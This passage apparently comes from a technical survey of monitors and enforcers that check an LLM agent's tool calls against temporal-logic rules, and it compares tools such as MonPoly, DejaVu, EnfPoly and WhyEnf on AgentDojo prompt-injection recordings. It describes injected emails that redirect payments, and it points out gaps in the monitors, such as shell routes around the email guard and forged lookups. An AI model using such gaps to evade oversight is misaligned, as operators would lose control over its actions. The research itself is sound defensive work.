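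Automata work with the spelling of a value, whereas DejaVu's codes record only when the value first appeared. For agent rules, this means that the log can contain an infinite relation, such as `internal(a)` for all addresses that end in "@corp". Order comparisons work without a guard because an automaton can compare two numbers digit by digit. The algorithm accepts free variables and any nesting of past and future operators, as long as the future ones have an upper time limit.

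The set of violations can also be infinite. If an author leaves the manager m free in the report rule, the output is an automaton that represents infinitely many pairs of report and manager. Another program can process the automaton, but a person investigating the incident needs only the number of the report that nobody approved.

Basin and colleagues left open whether their polynomial limit on memory carries over from tables to automata, because it is hard to bound an automaton's size. Automata were also much slower than tables in the tests of RC2SQL.

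### Quantifiers over the present events

The logic in which Bauer and colleagues restrict each quantifier to the values of current events is called LTL-FO. Their example for phone apps, with an agent's emails in place of text messages, is:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a:send. contact(a)
```

The variable `a` takes the addresses in the current `send` events. `contact` is a program, not a logged event, and it looks up an address in the contact list, which may change over time. The monitor calls `contact` only for addresses it already has, so it can evaluate `NOT contact(a)` by negating the result of the lookup, and no formula needs a guard.

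The rule about documents becomes very short:

```
ALWAYS FORALL d:read. ALWAYS FORALL a:send. cleared(a,d)
```

Each time the agent reads a document, the monitor starts a smaller monitor for that document, which checks the recipient of every later email. Bauer and colleagues call the machine that does this a *spawning automaton*. If `cleared` looks up the clearances in a database, the rule has the intended meaning. Permanent opt-outs are just as easy to write, as `ALWAYS FORALL a:withdrawn. ALWAYS NOT send(a)`.

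The address rule looks simpler but is harder to state. LTL-FO has only future operators, so at the time of the email the formula can't refer to an earlier mention. Restating the rule with a future operator, as "nobody gets an email until the user has mentioned them", requires a quantifier over addresses that haven't occurred yet. A rule writer could replace `ONCE mentioned(a)` with a program that remembers mentions, but the formula was supposed to avoid that kind of hand-written bookkeeping.

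| Rule | DejaVu | Automata | LTL-FO |
|---|---|---|---|
| send only to mentioned addresses | as written | as written | needs a program that remembers mentions |
| approver differs from requester | as written | as written | needs a program that remembers approvals |
| recipient cleared for every document read | as written | as written | with a program that looks up clearances |
| delete each download within an hour | no future operators | as written | only without the time limit |
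| at most $500 per payee and day | no sums or order comparisons | no sums | needs a program that adds up payments |

Bauer and colleagues also prove that no LTL-FO monitor can always report a violation as soon as no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule. An algorithm can do this for temporal logic without data, but for LTL-FO it would have to decide whether an arbitrary formula can be satisfied, which is undecidable. Their monitor's verdicts are always correct, but it can miss some violations.

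*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) uses a related restriction, the *freeze quantifier*, which binds a variable to a data value in the current event. Its monitor makes no assumptions about message delivery, and a late event can settle an open verdict but cannot change one already reached. This could help if an agent's tools write to separate logs.

### Published comparisons

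Havelund and colleagues compared DejaVu with the table-based MonPoly on three rules:

- *Access*: a user may access a file only while logged in and while the file is open.
- *File*: a program may close a file only if it opened the file in some mode and hasn't closed it since.
- *Queue*: each item enters and leaves a queue at most once, and items leave in the order in which they entered.

The traces consist mostly of logins, openings or entries, followed by a smaller number of closing events, so that the monitor has to store a lot of data. The table gives running times in seconds. DejaVu uses 20 bits for each variable, enough for about a million values.

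| Rule | Events | MonPoly | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| access | 11,006 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| access | 110,006 | 241.9 | 6.1 |
| access | 1,100,006 | 58,455.8 | 36.8 |
| file | 11,004 | 61.1 | 2.8 |
| file | 110,004 | 7,348.7 | 6.3 |
| file | 1,100,004 | unfinished after 16 hours | 30.3 |
| queue | 5,051 | 158.3 | 195.4 |
| queue | 10,101 | 1,140.0 | error |

On the access rule, MonPoly is faster than DejaVu on the shortest trace, but its running time grows more than a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in trace length. A monitor that revisits every stored row at every time point would slow down at roughly this rate. Havelund and colleagues report that DejaVu is up to 3,000 times faster, but the largest ratio between two finished runs in their results is about 1,600.

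The comparison is less favourable to DejaVu than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers translated the rules into MonPoly's language one to one, and rewriting rules can make a table-based evaluation much faster, as the counting optimization did for the suspicious brands. DejaVu also did badly on the queue rule, which compares every pair of items. It ran out of memory with 40 bits on the trace of 5,051 events and failed with a library error on the longer one. On the other two rules, using 60 bits instead of 20 only about doubled the running time on the longest traces.

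Later results don't settle which approach is faster. Zingg and colleagues call VeriMon's performance on a small benchmark "incomparable" to DejaVu's, and Huerta y Munive considers the two approaches hard to compare in general. Finite tables clearly outperformed decision diagrams in the tests of RC2SQL, but those tests covered only single database queries without time, and the diagrams came from another library, not DejaVu.

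*Reelay* (2026) compares DejaVu with a newer monitor that uses the same kind of diagram and reads logs in JSON, the usual format for tool calls. The times are averages per event, in microseconds:

| Rule | DejaVu | Reelay |
|---|---|---|
| access | 19.5 | 15.1 |
| commands | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| file operations | 13.4 | 9.6 |

The gap is wider for rules with time limits. DejaVu's timed extension finished neither of the two benchmarks before the timeout. Reelay finished both, although it also slows down as the time limits grow. The results without time limits don't show how fast DejaVu is on rules with windows such as "within the past hour".

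For LTL-FO, Bauer and colleagues compared their method's memory use with that of their earlier method, which rewrites the formula after each event. They tested each formula on five random traces of 100 events. In the clearest case, the rewritten formula gained a redundant part at every event, while the number of automaton states in the newer method stayed nearly constant. The two sizes have different units, so only their growth is comparable. According to Bauer and colleagues, growth is unavoidable for some rules with any method.

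### Rewriting by hand or evaluating as written

At these speeds, any tool that accepts the rules can check a session of a few hundred calls in very little time, so the choice between tools depends on other things. With DejaVu, the rule's author doesn't have to copy guards, a step in which even the published rules for MonPoly contained errors. A reviewer can also check `FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a))` against the English rule more easily than they can check a formula with two copies of `delete(u,f)`.

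But MonPoly's rejections sometimes catch a mistake in the rule itself. Suppose an author requires approval for deletions and writes `EXISTS u` where `FORALL u` belongs:

```
FORALL f. EXISTS u. (delete(u,f) IMPLIES ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,f))
```

In an infinite domain, there is always some u who isn't deleting f, and the implication is true for that u, so the rule can never be violated. DejaVu accepts the rule and approves every deletion without a warning. MonPoly rejects the rule's negation because the quantifier over u has no guard.

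DejaVu also differs from MonPoly in its output, which is one verdict for each event. This is enough for the address rule, since the event `send(eve)` contains the address. For the document rule, the event is `send(ben)`, and the operator has to find out separately that the document Ben lacked clearance for was the budget, which MonPoly's table would have listed.

DejaVu has no machine-checked proof like VeriMon's, and Zingg and colleagues found a problem in how it handles variable names in recursive rules. Someone who has rewritten a formula for MonPoly can still check the rewrite by running the original rule in DejaVu on the same log and comparing the time points of the violations. Kekatos and colleagues ran both tools on their recordings of agents, and the verdicts agreed. Such a comparison can reveal a wrong time limit or a captured variable, but not a mistake in the original rule.

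## Blocking a call before it runs

A monitor that reads a log can report a forbidden email only after the agent has sent it. To prevent the email, the operator has to run the check after the model proposes the call and before the tool executes it. The monitor's task is then smaller, because it has every argument of one proposed call and only has to allow or refuse it.

### One call with known arguments

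Suppose the agent proposes an email to `bob@y.org`. Putting this address into the violation formula of the address rule gives:

```
send("bob@y.org") AND NOT ONCE mentioned("bob@y.org")
```

The check assumes that the call goes ahead, so `send("bob@y.org")` is true. It then only has to evaluate `NOT ONCE mentioned("bob@y.org")`, which has no free variables and is either true or false. MonPoly accepts this formula, although it rejects `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)`. With the address filled in, the implication `send("bob@y.org") IMPLIES ONCE mentioned("bob@y.org")` is also acceptable, and it is false exactly when the call breaks the rule.

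Known values also make some of the copied guards unnecessary. The rule that the approver of a deletion must differ from the requester u failed because u had no guard under `ONCE`. If Ana asks the agent to delete the plan, u is "ana" and the check becomes:

```
NOT ONCE EXISTS m. (approve(m,"plan") AND NOT m = "ana")
```

The only variable left is m, and `approve(m,"plan")` restricts it. Checking email recipients also gets easier. The set of allowed recipients was infinite until the agent had read a document, but "may the agent write to Eve?" always has a yes-or-no answer, so one formula is enough.

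Finiteness still matters for variables that a quantifier binds. Suppose an author forgets the condition that the agent has read the document, and refuses an email to Ben if this formula is true:

```
EXISTS d. NOT ONCE cleared("ben",d)
```

The whole formula has no free variables, but the part after `EXISTS d` is true of every string for which Ben has no clearance. An infinite domain always contains such a string, so the rule would refuse every email. Adding `(ONCE read(d)) AND` before the negation limits d to the documents the agent has read, and the check works.

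### Searching the history or updating tables

Finiteness also matters for tables that the monitor fills before it knows the call. The rule that approvals by the requester's own subordinates don't count shows the difference. In this log, Ben reports to Ana when he approves the deletion of the plan and later moves to Cleo's team:

```
@0  approve (ben, plan) reports (ben, ana)
@50 reports (ben, cleo)
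```

A program that keeps the whole history can wait until someone asks for the deletion. If Ana asks at 60, it evaluates:

```
NOT ONCE EXISTS m. (approve(m,"plan") AND NOT reports(m,"ana"))
```

The program searches the log for approvals of the plan, finds Ben's at time point 0 and checks whether he reported to Ana at that time point. He did, so the program refuses the call, although Ben has since changed teams. The rule works as first written, without a future operator or labels for the approvals.

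A monitor that updates tables as events arrive must process the approval before the requester is known, so it needs the version with `tp(k)` to keep its tables finite.

The search is simple but reads the log again for every call. In a session with 300 events and 40 deletions, it reads at most 12,000 events, which takes a computer very little time. In a log with a million events, each deletion could require reading all of them, while the tables need only a few lookups. Keeping the full log also lets an operator add a rule in the middle of a session and apply it to everything that has happened. A monitor that discards old events can't do this because it has no table for the new rule.

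With either method, a refused call must not enter the trace as if the agent had made it. Otherwise a daily spending limit would count payments that never took place. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) describes how to do this with an unmodified MonPoly. The surrounding program saves the monitor's state before each time point. If MonPoly reports a violation, the program restores the saved state and feeds in the time point again without the blocked events.

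### Events that an enforcer can change

A program that changes a system's behaviour to make it comply with a rule is an *enforcer*. Hublet and colleagues built one, EnfPoly, by adding about 500 lines of code to MonPoly. They divide events into three kinds:

- The enforcer can prevent *suppressible* events.
- It can make *causable* events happen.
- It can only record *only-observable* events.

Their example is a building whose enforcer can close doors or keep them closed but can't hold them open. Opening a door is suppressible, closing it is causable, and a knock is only-observable. In EnfPoly's signature file, a minus sign marks suppressible events and a plus sign marks causable ones. For the address rule, an operator would write `mentioned(string)` and `send(string)-`, since the enforcer can stop an email but can't control what the user types.

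Whether these marks are correct depends on the system around the enforcer. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the EU's data protection law, notes that an action becomes suppressible if the system always asks the enforcer for permission first. If an agent can also send email through a shell command, and only the email tool asks for permission, `send` is not suppressible when the agent uses the shell. As Hublet, Basin and colleagues point out in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, the developers who connect the system to the enforcer have to ensure that each action reports the right event. They must also ensure that the system carries out the enforcer's changes.

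### Monitorable and enforceable rules

Roughly, a rule is *enforceable* if the enforcer can always satisfy it at the present time point by removing suppressible events and adding causable ones, whatever events the system and its users produce next. The theory behind EnfPoly covers rules of the form `ALWAYS φ` in which the truth of φ never depends on later events.

Every enforceable rule is a safety property, but some safety properties can't be enforced. One example is the rule that users must never type a password into the chat. If the logger records `password(p)`, the violation formula is `password(p)`, which has a finite table, so MonPoly can monitor the rule. But an enforcer can't prevent the violation, because the user has already typed the password when the event arrives.

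No algorithm can decide for every rule of this form whether it is enforceable, if there is at least one only-observable event and at least one suppressible event with two or more arguments. Hublet and colleagues prove this from the undecidability of validity in first-order logic. They also prove a positive result that resembles Codd's theorem. A rule is enforceable if and only if it is equivalent to `ALWAYS NOT ψ` for some *guarded* formula ψ without free variables, whose truth doesn't depend on later events. Guarded formulas have these forms:

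| Guarded formula | How the enforcer makes it false |
|---|---|
| `FALSE` | it is already false |
| a suppressible event, such as `send(a)` | prevent the event |
| `NOT` a causable event | make the event happen |
| `ψ AND φ`, with ψ guarded and φ any formula | make ψ false |
| `ψ OR χ`, with both guarded | make both false |
| `EXISTS x. ψ`, with ψ guarded | make ψ false for every x |

So far, "guard" has meant something that supplies a finite list of values, but in a guarded formula it means an event that the enforcer can change, and φ may contain any negation. The original rule about subordinates is guarded because it starts with the suppressible event `delete(u,f)`, although MonPoly can't monitor it in that form.

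| Rule, as written | Monitorable | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| `send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` | yes | yes, by refusing the email |
| `delete(u,f) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS m. (approve(m,f) AND NOT reports(m,u))` | no | yes, by refusing the deletion |
| `password(p)` | yes | no |

Whether a rule is enforceable depends only on which traces it permits and which events the enforcer can change. So rewriting a rule's formula into an equivalent one can make the formula monitorable, but it can't make an unenforceable rule enforceable.

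### How EnfPoly refuses an email

EnfPoly needs a formula that is both guarded and monitorable. The formula must also have no free variables, so the `EXISTS` that MonPoly's version leaves out comes back:

```
EXISTS a. (send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a))
```

Suppose the user has mentioned Ana and the agent proposes emails to Ana and Eve at the same time point. EnfPoly proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the table of the part after `EXISTS a`, which contains only Eve.
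2. For each row, it goes to the guarded side of the `AND`, which is `send(eve)`, and suppresses that event.
3. It evaluates the formula again without the event. The formula is now false, so EnfPoly stops.

Ana's email goes through. The command to suppress `send(eve)` contains the address, which the `EXISTS` hides in a monitor's output.

Step 3 is necessary because one correction can cause another violation. Suppose a rule also forbids leaving a user's request without an email or a notice to the user:

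```
(EXISTS a. (send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a))) OR
(((NOT notify()) AND request()) AND NOT EXISTS a. send(a))
```

If a request and an email to Eve occur together, only the first line is true. Once EnfPoly suppresses the email, the request has neither an email nor a notice, so the second line becomes true. EnfPoly then causes `notify()`, checks again and finds no violation.

This loop always ends because finite tables leave only finitely many events to change, and EnfPoly never undoes its own corrections. It can't undo them because each event name is either suppressible or causable, but not both. In theory, a simple enforcer also exists for all guarded formulas, but it might have to cause infinitely many events.

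Hublet and colleagues prove that EnfPoly's algorithm always produces a compliant trace and is *transparent*, meaning that it changes nothing if the proposed events already comply. In tests on random rules and traces, EnfPoly took at most 50% longer than MonPoly took for monitoring alone, and it was 4 to 20 times faster than MonPoly with saved and restored states. It averaged less than 0.1 milliseconds per event, a negligible delay for a tool call.

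### Approval within six days

EnfPoly can't enforce the rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days, because whether a publication complies depends on later events. It does accept some formulas with future operators, if their time intervals guarantee that they never depend on events after the present. The rule about subordinates with a copied `EVENTUALLY[0,7d] delete(u,f)` fails this test because its intervals let it depend on events up to seven days later.

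Deadlines require an enforcer that can act when the system is doing nothing. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024) present one, WhyEnf, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*. Like EnfPoly, it can respond to events, but it can also issue commands before each tick of the clock. In their example, a user asks on day 10 for some data to be deleted, the system has 30 days to comply, and nothing else happens until day 50. WhyEnf keeps track of the obligation and the days remaining, and on day 40 it adds a time point and causes the deletion. A rule that an agent must delete each download within an hour can work the same way, because the system can delete the file itself.

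The approval rule has the same form, but an approval is a person's decision. What WhyEnf does depends on which events the operator marks as controllable:

| Controllable event | Result |
|---|---|
| none | WhyEnf can't enforce the rule; a monitor can report missing approvals after the deadline |
| `approve` | WhyEnf creates an approval on the last day |
| `publish` | WhyEnf refuses every report that nobody approves at the very time point of its publication |

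If `approve` is causable, the published algorithm must choose a value for the manager m, and it chooses 0. The log then satisfies the rule, although nobody read the report. If `publish` is suppressible, WhyEnf can't determine in advance whether an approval will follow, so it blocks the call. It does so even if a manager approved the report the day before, because the rule counts only approvals from the moment of publication onwards.

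If an operator wants to block unapproved reports, the approval should come first. The violation formula is then `publish(r) AND NOT ONCE[0,6d] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)`, which EnfPoly can enforce as it does the address rule. If publication can't wait, the rule can offer an action that the system is able to carry out:

```
ALWAYS FORALL r. (publish(r) IMPLIES
  EVENTUALLY[0,6d] ((EXISTS m. approve(m,r)) OR retract(r)))
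```

With `retract` as the only causable event, WhyEnf withdraws a report on the sixth day unless a manager has approved it.

WhyEnf checks enforceability with typing rules. If the check fails, the tool suggests which events to make controllable. For a privacy rule that data use requires earlier consent or another legal ground, it would suggest making the use suppressible or making the consent or the legal ground causable. If an operator made consent causable, the enforcer would record consent that nobody gave.

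### What the later tools accept

WhyEnf doesn't require finite tables because it builds on WhyMon, a monitor that stores variable assignments in decision trees and can represent sets such as "everyone except Ana". Its typing rules still contain a weaker form of the safe-range condition. When the enforcer has to prevent violations for every value of a variable, any value that could break the rule must come from the formula or from events up to the present. Hublet and colleagues call such a variable *past-guarded*. In the address rule, `send(a)` makes `a` past-guarded, so `ALWAYS FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a))` is enforceable as written.

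The privacy rule about data use has the same form, except that consent depends on the category of data, while the legal ground depends on the data item. So the two sides of its `OR` have different columns, like the earlier approvals of recipients and documents. WhyEnf accepts the rule directly, but the researchers had to rewrite it by hand for EnfPoly. On synthetic logs with 25,600 time points, WhyEnf took 2.7 milliseconds per time point for this rule, and EnfPoly took 0.16 milliseconds.

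Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*. Their tool EnfGuard adds sums and other aggregations, functions on values and named definitions. It can therefore handle limits such as $500 per payee and day, which EnfPoly and WhyEnf can't. The monitoring formula for this limit needs a small change, because it stays true for hours after an overspend, even at time points with no payment to refuse. The enforcer's version starts with the proposed payment:

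```
pay(p,x) AND
  ((total <- SUM y; p ONCE[0,1d] pay(p,y) AND tp(i)) AND total > 500)
```

If the agent proposes payments of $300 and $250 to the same payee at one time point, EnfGuard's algorithm suppresses both, although either alone would have been within the limit. Giving each call its own time point avoids this.

Functions bring back the problem of infinity in another form. Suppose a rule requires a copy of every notice, with "Copy of" before the text:

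```
ALWAYS FORALL x. (notice(x) IMPLIES notice("Copy of " + x))
```

Each copy is itself a notice that needs a copy, so an enforcer that causes copies would never finish. EnfGuard's typing rules reject such formulas. If an event's arguments come from a function that can keep producing new values, that event may not also supply the function's input. The typing rules accept a rule that causes an alert with newly composed text if the alert's variables come from other events.

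Hublet and colleagues compared the tools on 39 policies for privacy, mobile-phone data, the Internet Computer, fraud and outlier detection:

| Tool | Policies supported | Rewriting by hand | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly (2022) | 7 | needed | no |
| WhyEnf (2024) | 17 | not needed | yes |
| EnfGuard (2025) | 39 | not needed | yes |
| MonPoly, which only reports violations | 31 | needed | yes |

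The totals favour EnfGuard because the researchers assembled this collection to evaluate it, and two of the six groups contain policies with user-defined functions that no other tool in the table supports. WhyEnf enforced two of the mobile-phone policies incorrectly. EnfGuard kept up with the logs' original speed on all policies but one, and its longest delay was below 20 milliseconds in most cases. EnfPoly was up to four times faster on the privacy rules it supports. For a rule that only refuses calls based on past events, the choice is therefore mostly between rewriting the formula for EnfPoly and using it as written in WhyEnf or EnfGuard.

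## Payee and recipient rules tested on recorded agent runs

An enforcer needs a list of known addresses to refuse emails to unknown ones. In the examples so far, the logger supplied this list as events such as `mentioned(a)`. Kekatos and colleagues instead had to build such lists from recordings that other researchers had made for different purposes. They measured how well rules using these lists separate attacks from ordinary work.

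### Recorded runs and rules about action types

Most of the recordings come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails or other text that the agent reads. Each run combines a user's task with an injected attack, except for *benign* runs, which have no attack. The benchmark labels whether each attack succeeded. The researchers turned the recorded tool calls into events and checked them against fixed formulas, without running a language model or blocking a live agent. The main results cover 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs.

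The study began with five generic rules. Each requires an approval before one type of risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or an export of data. The payment rule has this violation formula:

```
financial(a) AND NOT ONCE approved(a)
```

In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message with the task and cannot approve anything later. The table for `ONCE approved(a)` is therefore always empty, so the anti-join removes nothing and the rule reports every payment. Together, the five rules reported 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

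In 1,039 of the 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, users gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. But τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so it can't show how many attacks an approval rule would catch.

### Known payees and known contacts

The researchers illustrate a more precise payment rule with two banking runs that contain the same three calls. In each run, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number also occurs in the past transactions. In the attacked run, an email tells the agent to pay an account number that occurs nowhere else. A check of the last call alone can't distinguish the two runs, but a check of the payee's history can:

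```
transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p)
```

The rule for emails has the same form:

```
send(r) AND NOT ONCE known_contact(r)
```

Both formulas are monitorable for the same reason as the address rule. The hard part is filling the relation after `ONCE`. For payees, a script searches the earlier messages for account numbers that directly follow a label such as "recipient:" or "sender:", and ignores any in the middle of a sentence. For contacts, the address must occur in a field of an earlier tool result, such as the sender, the participants or the owner. The researchers fixed both patterns before looking at the attackers' addresses or the outcomes of the runs.

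The researchers made mistakes in a simpler part of the extraction, which assigns each tool to a type of action by searching its name for keywords. One keyword for approvals, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched the tool `invite_user_to_slack`. In the recordings from a Slack workspace, 595 calls therefore counted as approvals and turned off the rules for the rest of their runs. Another keyword, "transaction", matched tools that only list past transactions, so reading an account statement counted as a payment. Until they corrected these mistakes, the payee rule seemed to have no advantage over the rule about action types.

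The corrections raised detection by the five generic rules from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered their reports on benign runs from 31.7% to 29.3%. The researchers disclose that they made the corrections after seeing results. The final assignment matched their own labels for 47 of 54 tools. Testing the formulas could not have revealed these errors, because each formula correctly evaluated the events it received.

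### Detection and false alarms

The table compares each new rule with the rule that covers the same type of action but ignores the payee or recipient. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Recordings | Rule reports | Successful attacks reported | Benign runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| banking | any payment | 79.2% [75.7, 82.3] | 44.0% [26.7, 62.9] |
| banking | payments to unknown payees | 70.0% [66.1, 73.6] | 24.0% [11.5, 43.4] |
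| workspace | any export of data | 42.5% [38.3, 46.8] | 15.2% [7.6, 28.2] |
| workspace | emails to unknown recipients | 39.2% [35.1, 43.5] | 10.9% [4.7, 23.0] |

The rates for attacks are based on 576 successful attacks in the banking recordings and 518 in the workspace recordings, where the agent handles email and a calendar. The rates for benign runs are based on only 25 banking runs and 46 workspace runs. The payee rule reduced the number of reported benign runs from 11 to 6, and the recipient rule reduced it from 7 to 5.

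To get larger samples, the researchers pooled the benign runs of all models in AgentDojo's collection, for 700 banking and 1,376 workspace runs. The new rules withdrew the report in 75 banking runs and 37 workspace runs and added none. An exact McNemar test, which compares two verdicts on the same runs, gives p-values of 5.3 × 10⁻²³ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The p-values are less impressive than they look. A payment to an unknown payee is also a payment, so the payee rule can only withdraw reports. With 75 withdrawals and no additions, the test must give 2 × (1/2)⁷⁵, the published value. The pooled runs also aren't independent, because they repeat the same tasks with different models.

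The size of the reduction, 10.7 percentage points for banking and 2.7 for the workspace, is more informative. The payee rule reduced reports on benign banking runs for 20 of 22 models and left them unchanged for the other two. The median reduction across models was 8 points.

A rule "detects" an attack in this study if it reports any call in a run where the attack succeeded. The reported call may be the user's own payment rather than the attacker's, so a rule that raises many false alarms also gets a higher detection rate. Comparing the detection rate with the rate of reports on benign runs is therefore better. The rule about all payments reported runs with successful attacks 1.8 times as often as benign runs, and the payee rule 2.9 times as often. For the workspace, the ratio rose from 2.8 to 3.6.

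Even the better rule raises too many false alarms to block payments automatically. If one banking run in a hundred contained a successful attack, fewer than 3% of the payee rule's reports would concern an attack. A person who pays a new supplier triggers the rule just as an attacker does. Kekatos and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each new payee, but this isn't possible in AgentDojo, where each run has only one user message.

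The recordings also can't show what an agent does after a call is refused. In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful attacks, one of the generic rules flagged a call before the final harmful one, and in 342 more, one flagged the harmful call itself. An operator could have intervened in those runs, but the agent might have tried another way to reach the same goal.

### "The user mentioned it" and "it occurs in the trace"

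The relation after `ONCE` determines which payees the rule trusts, and the obvious choices give different results. Suppose the user in the banking example writes "Pay the supplier's invoice" without typing an account number:

| Relation | Supplier's account | Attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| the user typed the account number | refused | refused |
| the number occurs anywhere in the trace | permitted | permitted |
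| the number occurs as a recipient or sender in past transactions | permitted | refused |

The address rule, "Send only to addresses the user mentioned", uses the relation in the first row. Only the user's messages fill that relation, so it is hard for an attacker to influence, but the rule blocks every task in which the agent has to look up the address. With the relation in the second row, the rule is almost useless against prompt injection, because the agent normally reads the attacker's account number in the trace. The rule would still catch an account number that the model made up.

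ContrAgent, the framework in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, combines the first two. It treats a value as untrusted if the value occurs in a tool output and not in the user's message. For emails, this condition corresponds to the following formula, in which `output(a)` means that a tool returned the address a:

```
(send(a) AND ONCE output(a)) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)
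```

An address the model made up does not appear in any tool output, so this formula permits it, while the address rule refuses it. Permitting it is reasonable for a rule aimed only at prompt injection. An operator who also worries about misdirected emails should drop `ONCE output(a)`.

ContrAgent's developers also replayed AgentDojo runs. Across 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the rule blocked 0.8% of legitimate tasks. These results look much better than the payee rule's, but the developers took each task's set of legitimate values from the benchmark's reference solutions and default data, and ContrAgent blocks an untrusted value only if it is outside that set. Operators have no reference solutions for new tasks, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call,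 for example because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent.

### Trusting only answers to lookups

A relation of trusted values offers no protection if an attacker can write the text that fills it. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the definition of a known payee. A value counts only if it comes from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made. With `lookup(t)` for a call to the lookup tool t and `result(t,p)` for an answer that contains p, the rule becomes:

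```
transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS t. (lookup(t) AND NEXT result(t,p))
```

`NEXT` refers to the following time point, so the answer must come directly after the call.

For blocking calls, it is better to start from the answer and look back:

```
transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS t. (result(t,p) AND PREV lookup(t))
```

Since `ONCE` includes the present time point, the version with `NEXT` can depend on the event after the transfer, and the monitor may have to wait for it. The version with `PREV` depends only on events up to the transfer. The two differ only if the agent makes the lookup and the transfer at the same time point. In that case, the version with `PREV` correctly doesn't count the answer, because the agent hadn't yet received it when it chose the payee.

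An agent that makes several lookups at once receives some answers later than the next time point. If the log gives each call an identifier c, `result(c,p) AND ONCE lookup(c)` matches each answer to its call. Whoever writes the rule must also decide which tools count as lookups. Searching past transactions should count, but reading an inbox shouldn't, because anybody can send an email.

The change defeated the attack that the researchers tested. The new rule still reported 403 of the 576 successful banking attacks and 6 of the 25 benign runs, and the workspace counts stayed the same. An evaluation without an attacker who targets the relation would therefore have shown no difference between the two definitions. The new definition gives no protection if the attacker can forge a lookup call or control the tool that answers it.

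The researchers also propose that a trusted contact should predate the session and that an approval should cover the exact payee and amount. These conditions can't be tested on the recordings because AgentDojo doesn't record the fields needed, such as a session identifier, an approval identifier and the source of each value.

### What the agreement between monitors shows

The study's second collection, STAC, contains 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. On these, the researchers ran the unmodified MonPoly with the five generic rules combined into one formula. If `risky(c)` stands for an action of any of the five types in chain number c, the formula amounts to:

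```
risky(c) AND NOT ONCE approval(c)
```

Both parts of the formula contain the chain's number, so an approval in one chain doesn't count for a deletion in another. In chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a confirmation tool and deletes the record. The search and the read produce no events, the confirmation becomes `approval(395)`, and the deletion becomes `destructive(395)`, so the formula yields no violation. In chain 0, the only event is `export(0)`, which is a violation.

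MonPoly reported 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. VeriMon, DejaVu and a checker the researchers wrote reported the same 347. This agreement makes an error in the engines unlikely, because VeriMon is verified and DejaVu works by a different method.

The test is still weak because the log had only 357 time points with events, and 347 of them were violations. A program that reported a violation at every one would have been almost as accurate. All four monitors also read the same log, so they would have agreed just as well if the extraction had been wrong. Their agreement applies only to the approval rule, not to the payee and recipient rules.

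Because the recordings lack timestamps, the researchers wrote their own logs to test time limits. One rule allows an export only within 24 hours of the user's consent:

```
export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))
```

When consent was given at hour 0, MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 and reported one at hour 48 as a violation. After new consent at hour 50, it accepted an export at hour 60. MonPoly also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces that the researchers generated for seven such policies. These results confirm that the operators work as defined, but not that the rules would catch real attacks.

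### Unknown argument values in other systems

Several other systems check agents' tool calls against earlier events, and each must handle payees, addresses and order numbers that a rule's author can't list in advance.

*Maris* (2025) uses the same logic as the payee rule. It enforces privacy policies in systems of cooperating agents, such as a rule that one agent must not receive a certain piece of information. A generator reads the agents' prompts and tool descriptions and produces a signature file with a typed definition of each action. Before an agent's action runs, a parser turns it into an event and an enforcer checks it. According to Kekatos and colleagues, Maris calls MonPoly for this check, so its policies must be monitorable. They also note that its developers evaluated it on three applications of their own with 20 synthetic queries each.

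Agent-C, by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, avoids guards by quantifying over positions in the trace instead of values. A shortened version of one of its rules for an online shop reads:

```
before(get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
       f:find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
       state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f))
```

The agent may open an order only if an earlier search by email returned the order's owner. Agent-C translates this rule into a formula requiring that every call to `get_order_details` in the trace has a suitable search at an earlier position. The trace has finitely many past positions, and each contains definite values. The function `state` looks up the order's owner in the shop's database, so the trace doesn't have to contain this information.

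For each proposed call, Agent-C uses the solver Z3 to check whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If not, the model must generate another. The trace contains tool calls, their results and the tools' state, but no user messages. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an `action_confirmed` tool for a benchmark in which users must confirm changes. A relation of mentioned addresses would need a similar tool. If the model itself decides when to call it, an attacker who misleads the model can also corrupt the relation.

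The system that Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) present in *MENTOR* enforces company manuals, such as rules for business travel. One rule forbids booking a train or flight before the agent has checked the distance:

```
(booked_train(x,y) OR booked_flight(x,y)) AND NOT ONCE checked_distance(x,y)
```

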